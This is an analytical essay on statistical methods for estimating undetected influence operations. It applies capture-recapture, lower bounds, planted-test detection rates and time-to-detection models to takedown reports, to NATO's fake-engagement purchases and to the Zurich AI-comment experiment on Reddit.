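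Binette and Steorts also derive the size of the error when the assumption of no highest-order interaction is false. In large samples, the method returns the true hidden number multiplied by the interaction factor that the analyst assumed to be 1. If the true factor is 0.5, for instance, the estimate is half the true hidden number.

Differences in how easy cases are to find are enough to cause this. Suppose each case has its own chance of detection, the same on every list, and these chances average 10% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the study's formulas give an estimate of 40% of the true total with two lists, 67% with three and 75% with four. Under the same kind of model, however, three lists give too high a total when the average chance of detection is above 50%.

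### Chao's lower bound

Given these problems, it may be more realistic to estimate the smallest number of hidden cases that the data allow. The statistician Anne Chao derived a formula for this in the 1980s. It uses the number of cases on exactly one list, f1, and the number on exactly two, f2. For k lists,

hidden cases ≥ ((k − 1) / k) × f1² / (2 × f2).

In the invented table, 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 operations are on exactly one list and 6 + 4 + 5 = 15 are on exactly two. The bound is (2/3) × 45² / 30 = 45 hidden operations, or at least 107 in total. The factor of 2/3 corrects for having only three lists. Without it, the bound would be 67.5 hidden operations.

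An average of 15 operations appear on each of the three lists alone, and an average of 5 appear on each pair of lists but not the third, so the count falls by a factor of three from one list to two. If every operation were equally likely to appear on every list, the count would also fall by a factor of three from no lists to one, and there would be 15 × 3 = 45 hidden operations. In reality, some operations are more conspicuous than others, and the conspicuous ones are over-represented among those on two lists. This makes the fall from one list to two smaller than the fall from none to one, so the true hidden number is above 45.

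The bound has two advantages over the three-list formula. First, it doesn't use the number of operations on all three lists, so changing that count from 2 to 1 or 3 has no effect. One more or one fewer operation on exactly two lists would move it only to 42 or 48. Second, it remains valid if some operations had no chance of appearing on any list, since these only add to the hidden number.

However, the bound can be far below the true total. In the example where detection chances averaged 10%, the bound from three lists would be about 45% of the true total. A reader who treated it as a best guess would greatly underestimate the total.

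The formula may also fail to give a lower bound if its assumptions don't hold. Leads that one investigator passes to another are relatively harmless, because they usually increase f2 and so reduce the bound. The bound rises if cases on one list are less likely to appear on another. Missed matches also raise it, because one operation on two lists is then counted as two operations on one list each. One such error in the invented table raises the bound from 45 to 53. Lists of very unequal quality can also make the bound too high. If one list caught half of all cases and two others caught 9% each, the formula would give more than twice the true hidden number, even with independent lists and equally visible cases.

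### Lists that remove cases

A death register is an extreme example of a list that tends to share few cases with other lists, because people on it cannot join another list afterwards. Statisticians call this an absorbing list. A takedown may have the same effect, since others can no longer find a network that has gone offline.

Suppose 100 people have a disease at the start of a year and 40 of them die during it. A clinic would see 30 of the 100 if nobody died. If deaths and clinic visits happen at steady rates and don't influence each other, the clinic will see only about 24, because some patients die first. About 6 of these 24 will die later in the year. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate from the clinic's list and the death register is 40 × 24 / 6 = 160 people, which is too high because deaths have reduced the overlap between the lists.

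*A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data* (Schaller, Titman and McCrea, 2026) deals with this by modelling the order in which cases join lists. Every case starts on no list. At each moment it has some chance of joining each list, and this chance can rise or fall depending on which lists the case is already on. Once a case joins an absorbing list, it cannot join any other. The software estimates the rates that best reproduce the final table of overlaps, so analysts don't need to know when each case joined a list.

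Because the model has a direction in time, it can also describe a one-way relationship, such as a clinic that refers patients to a charity but receives none back. An ordinary log-linear model has only one factor for each pair of lists. When the lists are independent, the two models are mathematically equivalent. The new model still assumes that every case has the same rates and that the highest-order interaction is absent, so it doesn't solve the problem of hard-to-find cases.

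The researchers simulated four lists, one of them absorbing, and generated 500 datasets for each scenario. The ordinary log-linear model strongly tended to overestimate the total, and its estimates were usually much more scattered than the Markov model's. Choosing the model with the best AIC score did not help. The Markov model gave the steadiest results, although they were sometimes slightly too low. The test favoured the Markov model, because the researchers had used it to generate the data. A simpler alternative, forcing the log-linear model to include the pair interactions between the absorbing list and every other list, generally did better than the ordinary version.

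They then applied both models to 642 people in north-west England recorded on at least one of five lists, including death certificates, as having had a first stroke between July 1994 and June 1995. The Markov model put the total at between 777 and 816, depending on how the researchers chose the interactions, while the log-linear versions gave between 997 and 1,016. The gap is proportionally larger for hidden strokes alone, which number 135 to 174 under the Markov model and 355 to 374 under the log-linear one. Forcing in the extra interactions, which had worked well in the simulations, left the log-linear estimate at about 1,000. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and nobody knows how many people really had a first stroke that year, so the data do not settle which model is closer.

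## Applying list-based estimates to takedown reports

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of influence operations. The lists exist, though, and running the calculation on them would help show where the method fails.

OpenAI's and Meta's reports on the last months of 2025 are the best-matched pair. In March 2026, Meta described six influence networks it had removed between October and December. It says it aims to report comprehensively on such networks, which it does not aim to do for fraud or drug trafficking. OpenAI's February 2026 report described four influence operations from around the same time: "Trolling Stone", "No Bell", "Fish Food" and the Chinese "cyber special operations". No Bell appears to be the Russian network that Meta found posing as local news sources in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, which would put one case on both lists.

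The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 4 × 6 / 1 = 24 operations, 15 of which nobody listed. Other ways of counting the same cases are just as easy to defend:

| Counting decision | OpenAI's list | Meta's list | On both | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases as described | 4 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Meta's list has eight cases | 4 | 8 | 1 | 32 |
| Only networks where Meta mentions AI | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
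| Analyst missed one match | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| No Bell removed from OpenAI's list as a referral | 3 | 6 | 0 | No finite estimate |

The second row is there because Meta announces six short summaries in addition to two networks it covers at length, but prints only four summaries. Perhaps the six include the two networks covered at length.

The last row is the most serious problem. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on No Bell, so the companies themselves created the only overlap between the lists. Without that overlap, the formula divides by zero, but the population could still be small. If lists of three and six cases were independent, they would have no case in common 83% of the time in a population of 100, 32% of the time in a population of 20, and 9% of the time in a population of 12. At the usual 5% level, finding no overlap rules out only totals of 10 or fewer, and the lists already name nine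 operations.

Chao's lower bound is no steadier. It gives 16 hidden operations with one shared case and 4.5 with two.

### Operations that more than one source saw

Longer lists would make the estimates more stable, but only if analysts can match entries across lists, and many entries can't be matched. Google's one-line bulletin entries rarely contain enough detail to recognise the same operation in another list, and TikTok's headline counts contain none. The EEAS counts incidents, several of which can belong to one campaign. Matches are easiest to find where publishers mention each other.

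Several of the clearest examples involve sources that are not technology companies. VIGINUM, the French government's agency for countering foreign digital interference, studies Russian operations in Africa. Philstar, a Philippine news site, found part of a Chinese network on X that OpenAI calls "Nine-emdash Line". X appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers a campaign called "Tech and Tariffs".

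| Operation | Seen by | How the sources came to see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Bell | Meta, OpenAI | Meta passed its findings to OpenAI |
| Pakistani military network | An unnamed company, Meta | The company shared information with Meta |
| Freelancers posting for Russia in Africa | VIGINUM, Meta | Meta's own investigation, helped by VIGINUM's published work |
| Iranian websites known as Storm-2035 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI and Meta both drew on public reporting |
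| Actor behind "A2Z" | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI made the link after Anthropic published its case |
| Nine-emdash Line | OpenAI, Philstar | Independently |
| X accounts around Tech and Tariffs | X, OpenAI | Apparently independently |

The last two rows are the best evidence of independent detection, but in both cases the other detector published no usable list. Philstar reported on one network in a news story. X suspended the accounts but published nothing about them that an analyst could count.

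The X case also doesn't show that X recognized the accounts as part of an influence operation. OpenAI noticed that accounts from Tech and Tariffs, and from a related cluster that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked users' data, quoted the same unrelated person's post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended every one without prompting from OpenAI, but it may have removed them simply as spam.

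The A2Z match concerns an actor, not an operation. OpenAI says Anthropic's detailed reporting made the connection possible, but does not give the evidence for it. A2Z dates from 2024 and Anthropic's case from 2025, so an analyst would find no overlap by counting operations in a single year and one overlap by counting actors over both years.

By contrast, OpenAI does not link Tech and Tariffs to Nine-emdash Line. An X account from Tech and Tariffs had posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that Nine-emdash accounts had shared earlier, but OpenAI says this is not enough to establish a connection. That seems right, since anyone can copy an image. Some of Nine-emdash Line's videos had also appeared in an earlier operation identified by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. For now these count as separate operations, though later evidence could show that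 they are one.

### How the conditions fail

Shared leads, which make the estimate too low, are probably more common than the table suggests. Meta publishes technical indicators from its cases and gives approved researchers an archive of material from the networks it removes, which makes it easier for others to find the same operations. Removing referred cases works for No Bell because both companies disclosed the referral. For the Pakistani network, Meta did not name the company that helped it, so outsiders cannot look for the matching entry.

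The effect of a takedown depends on who carries it out. A ban by an AI company does not necessarily end an operation or hide it from others. Nine-emdash Line kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, so Philstar could still find it. Removal by a social platform can take a network out of view, which makes the estimate too high. Meta says that recent campaigns by one Iranian operator have abandoned Meta's services.

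Many networks come back in a different form. After Meta removed an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts that targeted Americans, the operators returned with cruder accounts. Some commented on protests inside Iran, and others posed as Americans and stayed mostly silent. A source that caught the new accounts might well record them as a new operation. This would add a case to one list and lose a match between the two lists, and both errors raise the estimate.

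Exposure can also change how an operation looks. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM's finding that "Stop News" drastically cut its use of AI images after Meta and OpenAI reported on it. Outside observers who recognise AI use mainly from images then become less likely to list Stop News as AI-enabled because an AI company has already listed it. This also makes the estimate too high.

Companies watch different places, which pushes the estimate both up and down. The Iranian network had been running dozens of fake American personas on X since 2024, but Meta could not list it until it expanded to Meta's own services. Gaps like this reduce the overlap between lists and raise the estimate. Operations that use neither company's services are missing from the total, which lowers it. Clumsy operations also lower it, because everyone finds them and the lists overlap more. Nine-emdash Line's accounts used stock photos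 and default usernames, and both OpenAI and a newspaper spotted them.

Two companies may not both list an operation, even when both could see it. Trolling Stone, the campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader, had at least six Facebook Pages, all registered on 14 or 15 October 2025. It does not appear among the networks Meta removed that quarter. Meta may have removed the Pages later or decided that they did not meet its threshold.

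Inconsistent naming causes the most trouble for Iranian operations. In 2018 Meta removed a network called Liberty Front Press, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tracked related activity as "Endless Mayfly". Microsoft later reported an operation it called Storm-2035, while other investigators were following the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a propaganda group under US sanctions. Investigators reported IUVM and Storm-2035 as separate operations until OpenAI found a ChatGPT account that had written French articles for a Storm-2035 website and English ones for an IUVM website.

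In December 2025 Meta attributed the whole series to IUVM, from the 2018 network to websites aimed at the 2024 US election. Many of the websites had moved to new servers at the same time in early 2024, and recent ones reused the same analytics tags and page footers. The pattern was so rare that searching for it led to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of the 2018 network.

An analyst who compared Meta's and Microsoft's lists in 2024 would probably have found no match here. Today the same analyst would find one and would merge several of Meta's older entries into a single case. Both changes lower the estimate. Lists keep changing after publication, in this case for seven years, so an estimate based on recent reports will tend to be too high because some matches have not been found yet. Merging too many entries would make the estimate too low. OpenAI suggests that a single operator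 may work for distinct networks, so a shared operator is weak grounds for merging entries.

Some entries may not belong on the list. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes Chinese users who ran X accounts posing as journalists and analysts. Their main purpose appears to have been collecting intelligence, although the accounts look like an influence operation. The operators translated offers to pay $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy and to buy classified documents. A security company might reasonably classify this as espionage. OpenAI's list would then contain a case that the other list excludes by definition, and the estimate would be too high.

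People can also be part of a network without knowing it. Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages in the African freelancer case, and thinks most of the freelancers did not know that Russians were behind the work. The operation was real, so this does not affect a count of operations, but a count of fake accounts that included the freelancers' own profiles would be too high. Meta has since revised its rules to help uninvolved communities stay on its services when an operation targets or infiltrates them.

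Outside checks do sometimes lead to corrections. OpenAI had put Stop News in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the operators had probably invented the partnerships and exploited security flaws to plant material on the sites. OpenAI lowered the grade to Category 2.

These errors don't cancel predictably. For a large, clumsy, much-studied actor such as Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, the main problems are that investigators share leads and the operations are easy to spot, so the estimate is probably too low. For small operations that use one AI model and one platform, the lists barely overlap and the estimate could be far too high. When the lists combine both groups, the net error depends on the proportion of each, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find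 out. Splitting the cases by actor would leave most groups with no cases that appear on more than one list.

### Leaks and criminal charges

A contractor's own files would make a much better second list, because a contractor records its campaigns whether or not a platform notices them. Suppose leaked files name 20 campaigns that a contractor actually ran, and takedown reports describe 8 of them. The reports cover about 40% of that contractor's campaigns. If the reports describe 30 of its campaigns in total, the contractor ran about 75.

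Two well-known leaks come close to providing a clean list of campaigns. In 2024 several news organisations reported on internal documents from the Social Design Agency, one of the contractors behind the Russian campaign Doppelganger. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that offered AI tools for propaganda. But a contractor's files mix finished work with sales pitches, and contractors have good reason to exaggerate to their clients. An analyst who counts plans that never went ahead will underestimate the detection rate and overestimate the total. An analyst could easily make this mistake with the Rybar proposals for Africa, which never visibly went ahead.

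The companies that suffer leaks are not typical either. Meta had been exposing Doppelganger since 2022, so its takedown lists probably cover the Social Design Agency far better than they cover an obscure contractor. Applying the agency's detection rate to everyone else would then make the estimated total too low. GoLaxy's documents contain more about its tools and the people it profiled than about accounts anyone could match with a takedown. The best use of either leak is to estimate the detection rate for that one company, with a separate check that each campaign ran.

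Criminal charges make even weaker lists. In a 2023 criminal complaint, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of a campaign to silence dissidents abroad. According to OpenAI's summary, the alleged tactics included running fake social media accounts, hacking into livestreams and trying to recruit sympathetic influencers. Prosecutors can get evidence that no platform has, but they don't work independently of the platforms. Meta says it shares leads with law enforcement when appropriate. Criminal cases are therefore more likely to cover operations that platforms already know about, which makes the estimate too low.

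A criminal case may also cover one operation or dozens. Charges can take years and depend on whether prosecutors can identify the people involved and claim jurisdiction over them. The allegations are still useful for matching because they connect tactics and organisations that other sources describe separately. In August 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user who later asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" described many of the same tactics as the complaint.

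### A lower bound for one actor on one platform

Today's reports support some lower bounds on the number of AI-enabled operations, but not an estimate of the total, either worldwide or for any single country. The lower bounds come from counting distinct cases, which requires no assumptions about undetected operations.

Operations from China that posted on X are a good example. OpenAI's reports between February 2025 and June 2026 describe at least six that used AI:

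- "Sponsored Discontent", which attacked the dissident Cai Xia
- VAGue Focus
- Nine-emdash Line
- the campaign against Sanae Takaichi
- "Data Center Bandwagon"
- Tech and Tariffs

If each of these is a separate operation, the lower bound is six. A sceptic could reduce it to two by excluding VAGue Focus as espionage and merging the operations that resemble each other. The attacks on Cai Xia looked like Spamouflage, and OpenAI says it might have attributed them to that network if the same users had not also placed articles in Latin American newspapers. Nine-emdash Line and the Takaichi campaign also resembled Spamouflage, and the Marcos images connect Tech and Tariffs to Nine-emdash Line. Merging all of these leaves one big operation, plus Data Center Bandwagon, which OpenAI traced to a private technology company working for provincial governments. But most of these mergers lack evidence under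 the rule that an operation needs shared operators and shared brands or methods, so five or six is probably the better figure.

X and OpenAI could do much more than this with data they already have. OpenAI finds accounts by searching the web for text that its models wrote, which X cannot do. X finds them from its own records of logins and behaviour. Usernames are unique, so matching accounts would be nearly exact. Many of the X accounts that posted Nine-emdash Line's text were already gone by the time OpenAI wrote about them. If OpenAI published how many accounts it had found and how many of those X had suspended before anyone else reported them, the proportion suspended would estimate X's detection rate for this kind of account. The estimate would have a clear meaning, though it would probably be too high for more careful operators.

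### Using a random sample as one of the lists

Most of the problems above arise because both lists consist of whatever investigators happened to find. Replacing one list with a random sample, which the biostatistician Robert Lyles and colleagues call an "anchor stream", avoids many of these problems.

The Atlanta cancer study that Doerfler and colleagues describe shows how the calculation works. Among 1,029 breast cancer survivors, hospital reports supplied 64 confirmed recurrences. The random sample of 200 patients contained 31 recurrences, of which the hospitals had reported 12 and missed 19.

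1. The sample contained 188 patients who were not on the hospital list, and 19 of them (10.1%) had had a recurrence.
2. The whole population contained 1,029 − 64 = 965 patients who were not on the hospital list.
3. If the same 10.1% applied to all of them, the hospitals had missed about 97.5 cases.
4. Adding the 64 known cases gives 161.5, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 204.

The hospitals had therefore reported about 40% of the recurrences. This estimate needs no assumption about why they missed the rest, because the random draw gave every missed case the same chance of being sampled. The sample alone would have given almost the same total, 159.5, but with a wider interval of 113 to 206. Chapman's formula also works with these data, but its interval is even wider, 120 to 263, because it doesn't use the sampled patients who had no recurrence.

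The design requires a closed population of known size, which a platform has for its accounts but nobody has for operations. Suppose 200,000 accounts on a platform posted about an election during one month, and the platform has already linked 600 of them to influence operations. Investigators draw 5,000 accounts at random. Fifteen are among the 600, and investigators judge that 15 of the other 4,985 also belong to operations. Each of these newly found accounts represents 40 in the full population, so the platform has missed about 600. The estimated total is about 1,200, with a 95% interval of roughly 940 to 1,590, and the platform has caught about half.

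This counts accounts, and estimating the number of operations takes another step. An operation with 300 accounts in the population would almost certainly have at least one in the sample, but one with 15 accounts, about the size of several networks on Meta's lists, would have about a 32% chance. Investigators can correct for this by counting each 15-account operation they find as about three, but only if they can trace the whole network from the sampled accounts.

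Doerfler and colleagues point out that analysts can combine several unrepresentative lists into one, so it would not matter that Meta, OpenAI and outside researchers share leads. The random sample can also be larger in some groups than in others, so investigators could sample heavily among new accounts that post in bulk and lightly among the rest. This matters because 5,000 checks at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

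The harder requirement is that investigators classify every sampled case correctly, and even the cancer study fell short of this. Its random sample included 15 recurrences that reviewers had confirmed from the hospital reports, and a second review rejected three of them, although it followed the same procedure. Deciding whether a stranger's account belongs to a foreign propaganda network is surely harder than identifying a recurrence from a medical file. In the illustration, each genuine user whom investigators mistook for an operative would add 40 accounts to the estimate.

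To run such a study, a platform would have to provide:

- a complete list of the accounts in the chosen population, including those it has since removed
- a random draw by someone who cannot see which accounts the platform has already flagged
- login, device and registration records for every sampled account, because public posts rarely settle the question
- the results for accounts that investigators cleared, as well as for those they didn't

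Outside researchers cannot get a representative list from what the companies now share. Meta's research archive, for example, contains material from networks that Meta has already removed, so it can serve only as the unrepresentative list. An AI company could draw its own sample from users who ask for batches of political comments, but its staff would have to read the private conversations of thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent. The company also would not always learn whether anyone posted the comments.

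## Measuring how often and how quickly operations are detected

List-based estimates infer the detection probability, p, from cases that somebody caught. A more direct approach is to create some test cases, wait, and see how many the platform catches. The testers know how many they created, so the share caught is an estimate of p, and

hidden total = published cases / p.

Suppose a platform's managers commission 20 harmless test networks without telling their own investigators, who catch 8 of them. The estimated detection probability, p, is then 40%. If the same investigators published 30 real operations that year, the estimated total is 30 / 0.4 = 75. With only 20 tests, the 95% interval for p runs from 19% to 64%, so the total could be from about 47 to 157. This method doesn't need two independent lists, but the test networks must be about as hard to catch as real ones. Two real tests partly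 match this design.

### Buying fake engagement

Since 2019, NATO StratCom COE has tested how well platforms resist paid manipulation. In the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), researchers set up 28 fake accounts between September and November 2025, four on each of seven platforms. They published 126 non-political posts and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten commercial providers. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that had supplied the engagement. Because they found these accounts by buying engagement, the sample did not depend on what the platforms had already caught.

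Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers checked which accounts still existed. The platforms had removed 50.4% of them on average, compared with about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. The last column of the table divides 1,000 removals by each platform's removal rate.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks | Accounts implied by 1,000 removals |
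| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 1,040 |
| X | 82% | 43% | 1,220 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 1,820 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | 1,820 |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 2,560 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 4,550 |
| TikTok | 4% | 83% or 68% | 25,000 |

The researchers give two engagement figures for TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in a table. In the text, they group TikTok with Instagram among the weaker performers, which fits 83.13%. But they also list it among the three platforms that improved most, which fits 68.13% better. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 4% figure, which concerns accounts. They make a similar slip for X, crediting it with removing about half of the fake accounts in the executive summary but 82% in the main text.

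Removing fake accounts doesn't necessarily remove their engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky left all of it. Counting removed accounts can therefore make enforcement look effective even when posts keep their bought popularity.

When the detection rate p is low, small errors in it greatly change the estimated total. If a platform removed 1,000 accounts and that was 4% of the operation accounts on it, the total would be 25,000. At 3% the total would be about 33,000, and at 5% it would be 20,000. At 50% the total would be 2,000, and an error of one percentage point would change it by only about 40 accounts.

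The average of 50.4% is also easy to misuse. It is the mean of the seven platforms' rates, not weighted by how many of the 30,011 accounts each platform had. If VKontakte and TikTok each removed 1,000 accounts, dividing the 2,000 removals by the two platforms' average rate of 50% would give an estimate of 4,000 accounts in total. Dividing each platform's removals by its own rate gives about 26,000, nearly all of them on TikTok.

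The large sample makes the rates look more precise than they are. Ten providers on seven platforms supplied at most 70 batches of accounts, and a platform that recognises one provider's accounts can remove the whole batch. The sample also leaves out any accounts that platforms blocked before delivery. Providers delivered about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024, and the researchers treat slower delivery as a sign of better defences. If they are right, the removal rates understate how many accounts the platforms caught.

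Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the surviving accounts to the platforms. Within five days, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of its reported accounts, the highest share on any platform, and X had removed 2.5%. Five days is much shorter than five weeks, but the gap between 2.5% and X's earlier 82% suggests that the survivors were harder to catch, or that X gives little weight to user reports. If they were harder to catch, an operator who used only accounts like these would face a much lower p than average.

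The researchers' own 28 accounts are arguably a better stand-in for an operation's main accounts, because they published the posts. Two months after the launch, Bluesky had removed all four of its accounts and X had removed two. The researchers mention no removals on other platforms. If there were none, the overall removal rate was 6 out of 28, or 21%. Four accounts per platform is too few to compare platforms. X's two out of four, for example, is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 93%.

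### From bought likes to state operations

The best argument for dividing published counts of influence operations by these rates is that propagandists and spammers use some of the same accounts. Some accounts that delivered the engagement had also boosted political content, including criticism of the EU's Digital Services Act on X and pro-Kremlin posts on VKontakte. On Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, they amplified material about China's military strength. The researchers could not establish who was behind this activity, so it isn't proof that governments were customers. But at least one covert operation, the network that Meta traced to France and Spain, seems to have bought from the same market.

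The experiment's rates may not carry over to state operators, and the error could go in either direction. State operators may use more convincing accounts than the providers do, which would make p lower for careful operations. Cyabra, a company that contributed an analysis to the experiment, found that newer AI-run accounts blend into genuine conversations and are harder to detect than old-fashioned spam bots.

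Second, platforms have specialist teams for political manipulation, and those teams had no particular reason to look at non-political test posts. This would make p higher for state operations. TikTok's response shows that attention can matter a lot. When the researchers shared a sample of the manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the others.

The third problem is that the experiment measures how often accounts are removed, not how often operations are detected. If each account had an independent 4% chance of removal, an operation with 30 accounts would have a 71% chance of losing at least one. But an operation can lose accounts to a spam filter without anyone exposing it, as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently did.

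The StratCom figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly platforms remove cheap accounts rented in bulk, but a poor one to the share of operations that end up in a takedown report.

### An accidental test on Reddit

A University of Zurich study came closer to testing the detection of a whole operation, although its purpose was to measure how persuasive AI is. The researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the study ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used 34 accounts, which posted more than 1,500 comments. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March, after the study had ended, and the moderators told the public on 26 April.

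The researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media article. A shadowban hides an account's posts from others without telling its owner. The moderators' announcement, CMV Mod Team's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), lists 13 accounts that were still active, which matches the number left over. Both figures come from the researchers' disclosures.

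Reddit therefore caught 62% of the accounts on its own, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 76%. The other 13 stayed up through the end of the study and for about 40 days afterward, because the moderators had not yet asked Reddit to remove them. Two days after the announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had banned every account involved and had been able to detect many of them, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

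However, nobody detected the operation as a whole. Lee said Reddit did not know about the experiment until after it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The moderators did not know either. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that the forum's users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The researchers wrote it while the study was still running, and some users may have kept suspicions to themselves.

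Reddit caught most of the accounts but missed the operation they belonged to. A list of Reddit's known influence operations would have omitted this one, and a count of its banned spam accounts would have included 21 of the operation's accounts with no sign that they were connected. One missed operation is weak evidence about p, since a system that catches 90% of operations would still miss one in ten. But it does show that a platform can remove most of an operation's accounts without linking them, which is one way an operation stays out of the public record.

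The Reddit and StratCom rates also cover different lengths of time. If accounts face a constant risk of removal, a rate of 50% in five weeks means that half the remaining accounts are removed every five weeks. If all 34 Zurich accounts were active for the full four months, half would have been removed about every 12 weeks. Nobody has published the accounts' start dates, so the true pace may have been faster. Any estimate of p should state the length of time it covers.

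The study caused a serious ethical dispute. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had inferred users' characteristics, such as age and political orientation, to personalise arguments, and had not consulted the university's ethics commission again before doing so. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable.

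After the moderators complained, the ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny of such studies. It said it had no legal power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Lee called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit would make formal legal demands. The preliminary paper was later taken offline.

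The moderators have the stronger case, because people who came to argue with other people had no chance to refuse. The same problem limits planted-case tests in general, since the more a test resembles a real influence operation, the better it measures p and the more it deceives people who have not agreed to take part. Buying engagement on non-political posts does less harm, but it tests for something other than an influence operation. A platform could avoid much of the problem by running test networks whose posts are visible only to its own detection systems, but this would not test detection that depends on user complaints.

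### Recall against a platform's own list

Researchers who build detection software often report its recall, or sensitivity, which is the share of accounts from known operations that it finds in test data. Recall differs from the p in the formula, which is the share found of all cases, not only known ones.

In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) tested software that groups Twitter accounts sharing both suspicious characteristics and favourite narratives, without learning from labelled examples. On five operations from three countries, which had posted on four topics, it performed almost as well as software that did learn from labelled examples. They chose times and topics where operations were already known to be active, which is a sensible way to compare methods but excludes operations that nobody has identified.

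Suppose a platform has listed 20% of the operations on its service. New software finds 90% of those on the list but only 10% of the rest, which are better hidden. Its recall over all operations is

(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%.

An analyst who used the published recall of 90% would estimate that 40 detected operations came from a total of about 44. With the correct figure, the total is about 154. The gap is likely to be widest when the software looks for the same signals the platform used to compile its list, because the platform has then selected the cases the software is good at finding.

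Testing against a list can also make software look worse than it is. If it flags 1,000 accounts and 600 are on the list, its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are genuine cases, appears to be 60%. But some of the other 400 may belong to operations that the platform missed. If 150 do, the precision is 75%. Software therefore scores lower for finding new operations, which is what analysts want it to do. Planted cases avoid both problems because the testers know about every case in advance. So does a random sample, if investigators can classify its accounts correctly.

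### Estimating the hidden stock from time to detection

Another method uses time instead of detection rates. A hotel with 10 new guests a day, each staying three days, has 30 guests on an average night. In the same way, the average number of hidden operations at any moment is

hidden stock = new operations per year × average years undetected.

Epidemiologists use this rule as prevalence = incidence × duration, and researchers who study queues call it Little's law. Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, applied it to terror plots. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) identified 35 plots between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011, of which 28 ended in arrests and seven in completed or attempted attacks.

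The end dates were easy to establish, but the start dates were not, so Kaplan gave each plot an earliest and a latest plausible start from court records and press reports. The men who plotted to attack the Fort Dix army base, for example, trained with firearms in January 2006 and scouted the base that August. Police arrested them in May 2007, so the plot had lasted between about 9 and 16 months. Thirty plots had enough information for this, and their estimated average duration was 270 days, or 0.74 years. The rest is arithmetic:

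1. Thirty plots in 9.8 years is 3.06 plots a year.
2. 3.06 × 0.74 = 2.26 plots in progress at any time, with a 95% interval of 1.42 to 3.6.
3. Scaling up by 35/30 for the five plots without start dates gives 2.64.

Kaplan's slides *Terror Queues* (2026) give a conservative upper limit of seven plots at any one time. Kaplan suggests that such a small number may mean the United States is overspending on counterterrorism, or that the spending is the reason there are so few plots, but the estimate cannot show which is true.

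The figure covers plots in progress, including any that police had already infiltrated. For influence operations, the relevant duration is the time until someone detects them, which is shorter than the time until a takedown report appears. Publishers of these reports rarely say when they first noticed an operation.

A more serious problem is that analysts know durations only for operations that someone caught. Kaplan's method assumes that every plot ends in an attack or an arrest, and explicitly leaves out plots that fizzle out. That is tolerable for terrorism, because an attack is hard to miss. But an influence operation can end when a contract runs out, without any outsider learning that it existed. Such an operation adds nothing to the count of new operations or to the average duration, so the method estimates only the operations that someone will eventually catch.

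Even operations that investigators will eventually find can be missing from the data if they take a long time to find. Suppose 20 AI-enabled operations start each year for four years. Investigators find half of them after one year and would find the other half after five. At the end of the fourth year, every known operation took one year to find, and investigators are finding 10 a year, so the formula gives 10 hidden operations. The true number is 50, because the 40 slow ones are also still undetected. Kaplan corrects for the fact that plots longer than the study period could not appear in the data, but no correction can reveal a group of long-lived operations if none has been caught yet. This matters especially for AI-enabled operations because they are recent.

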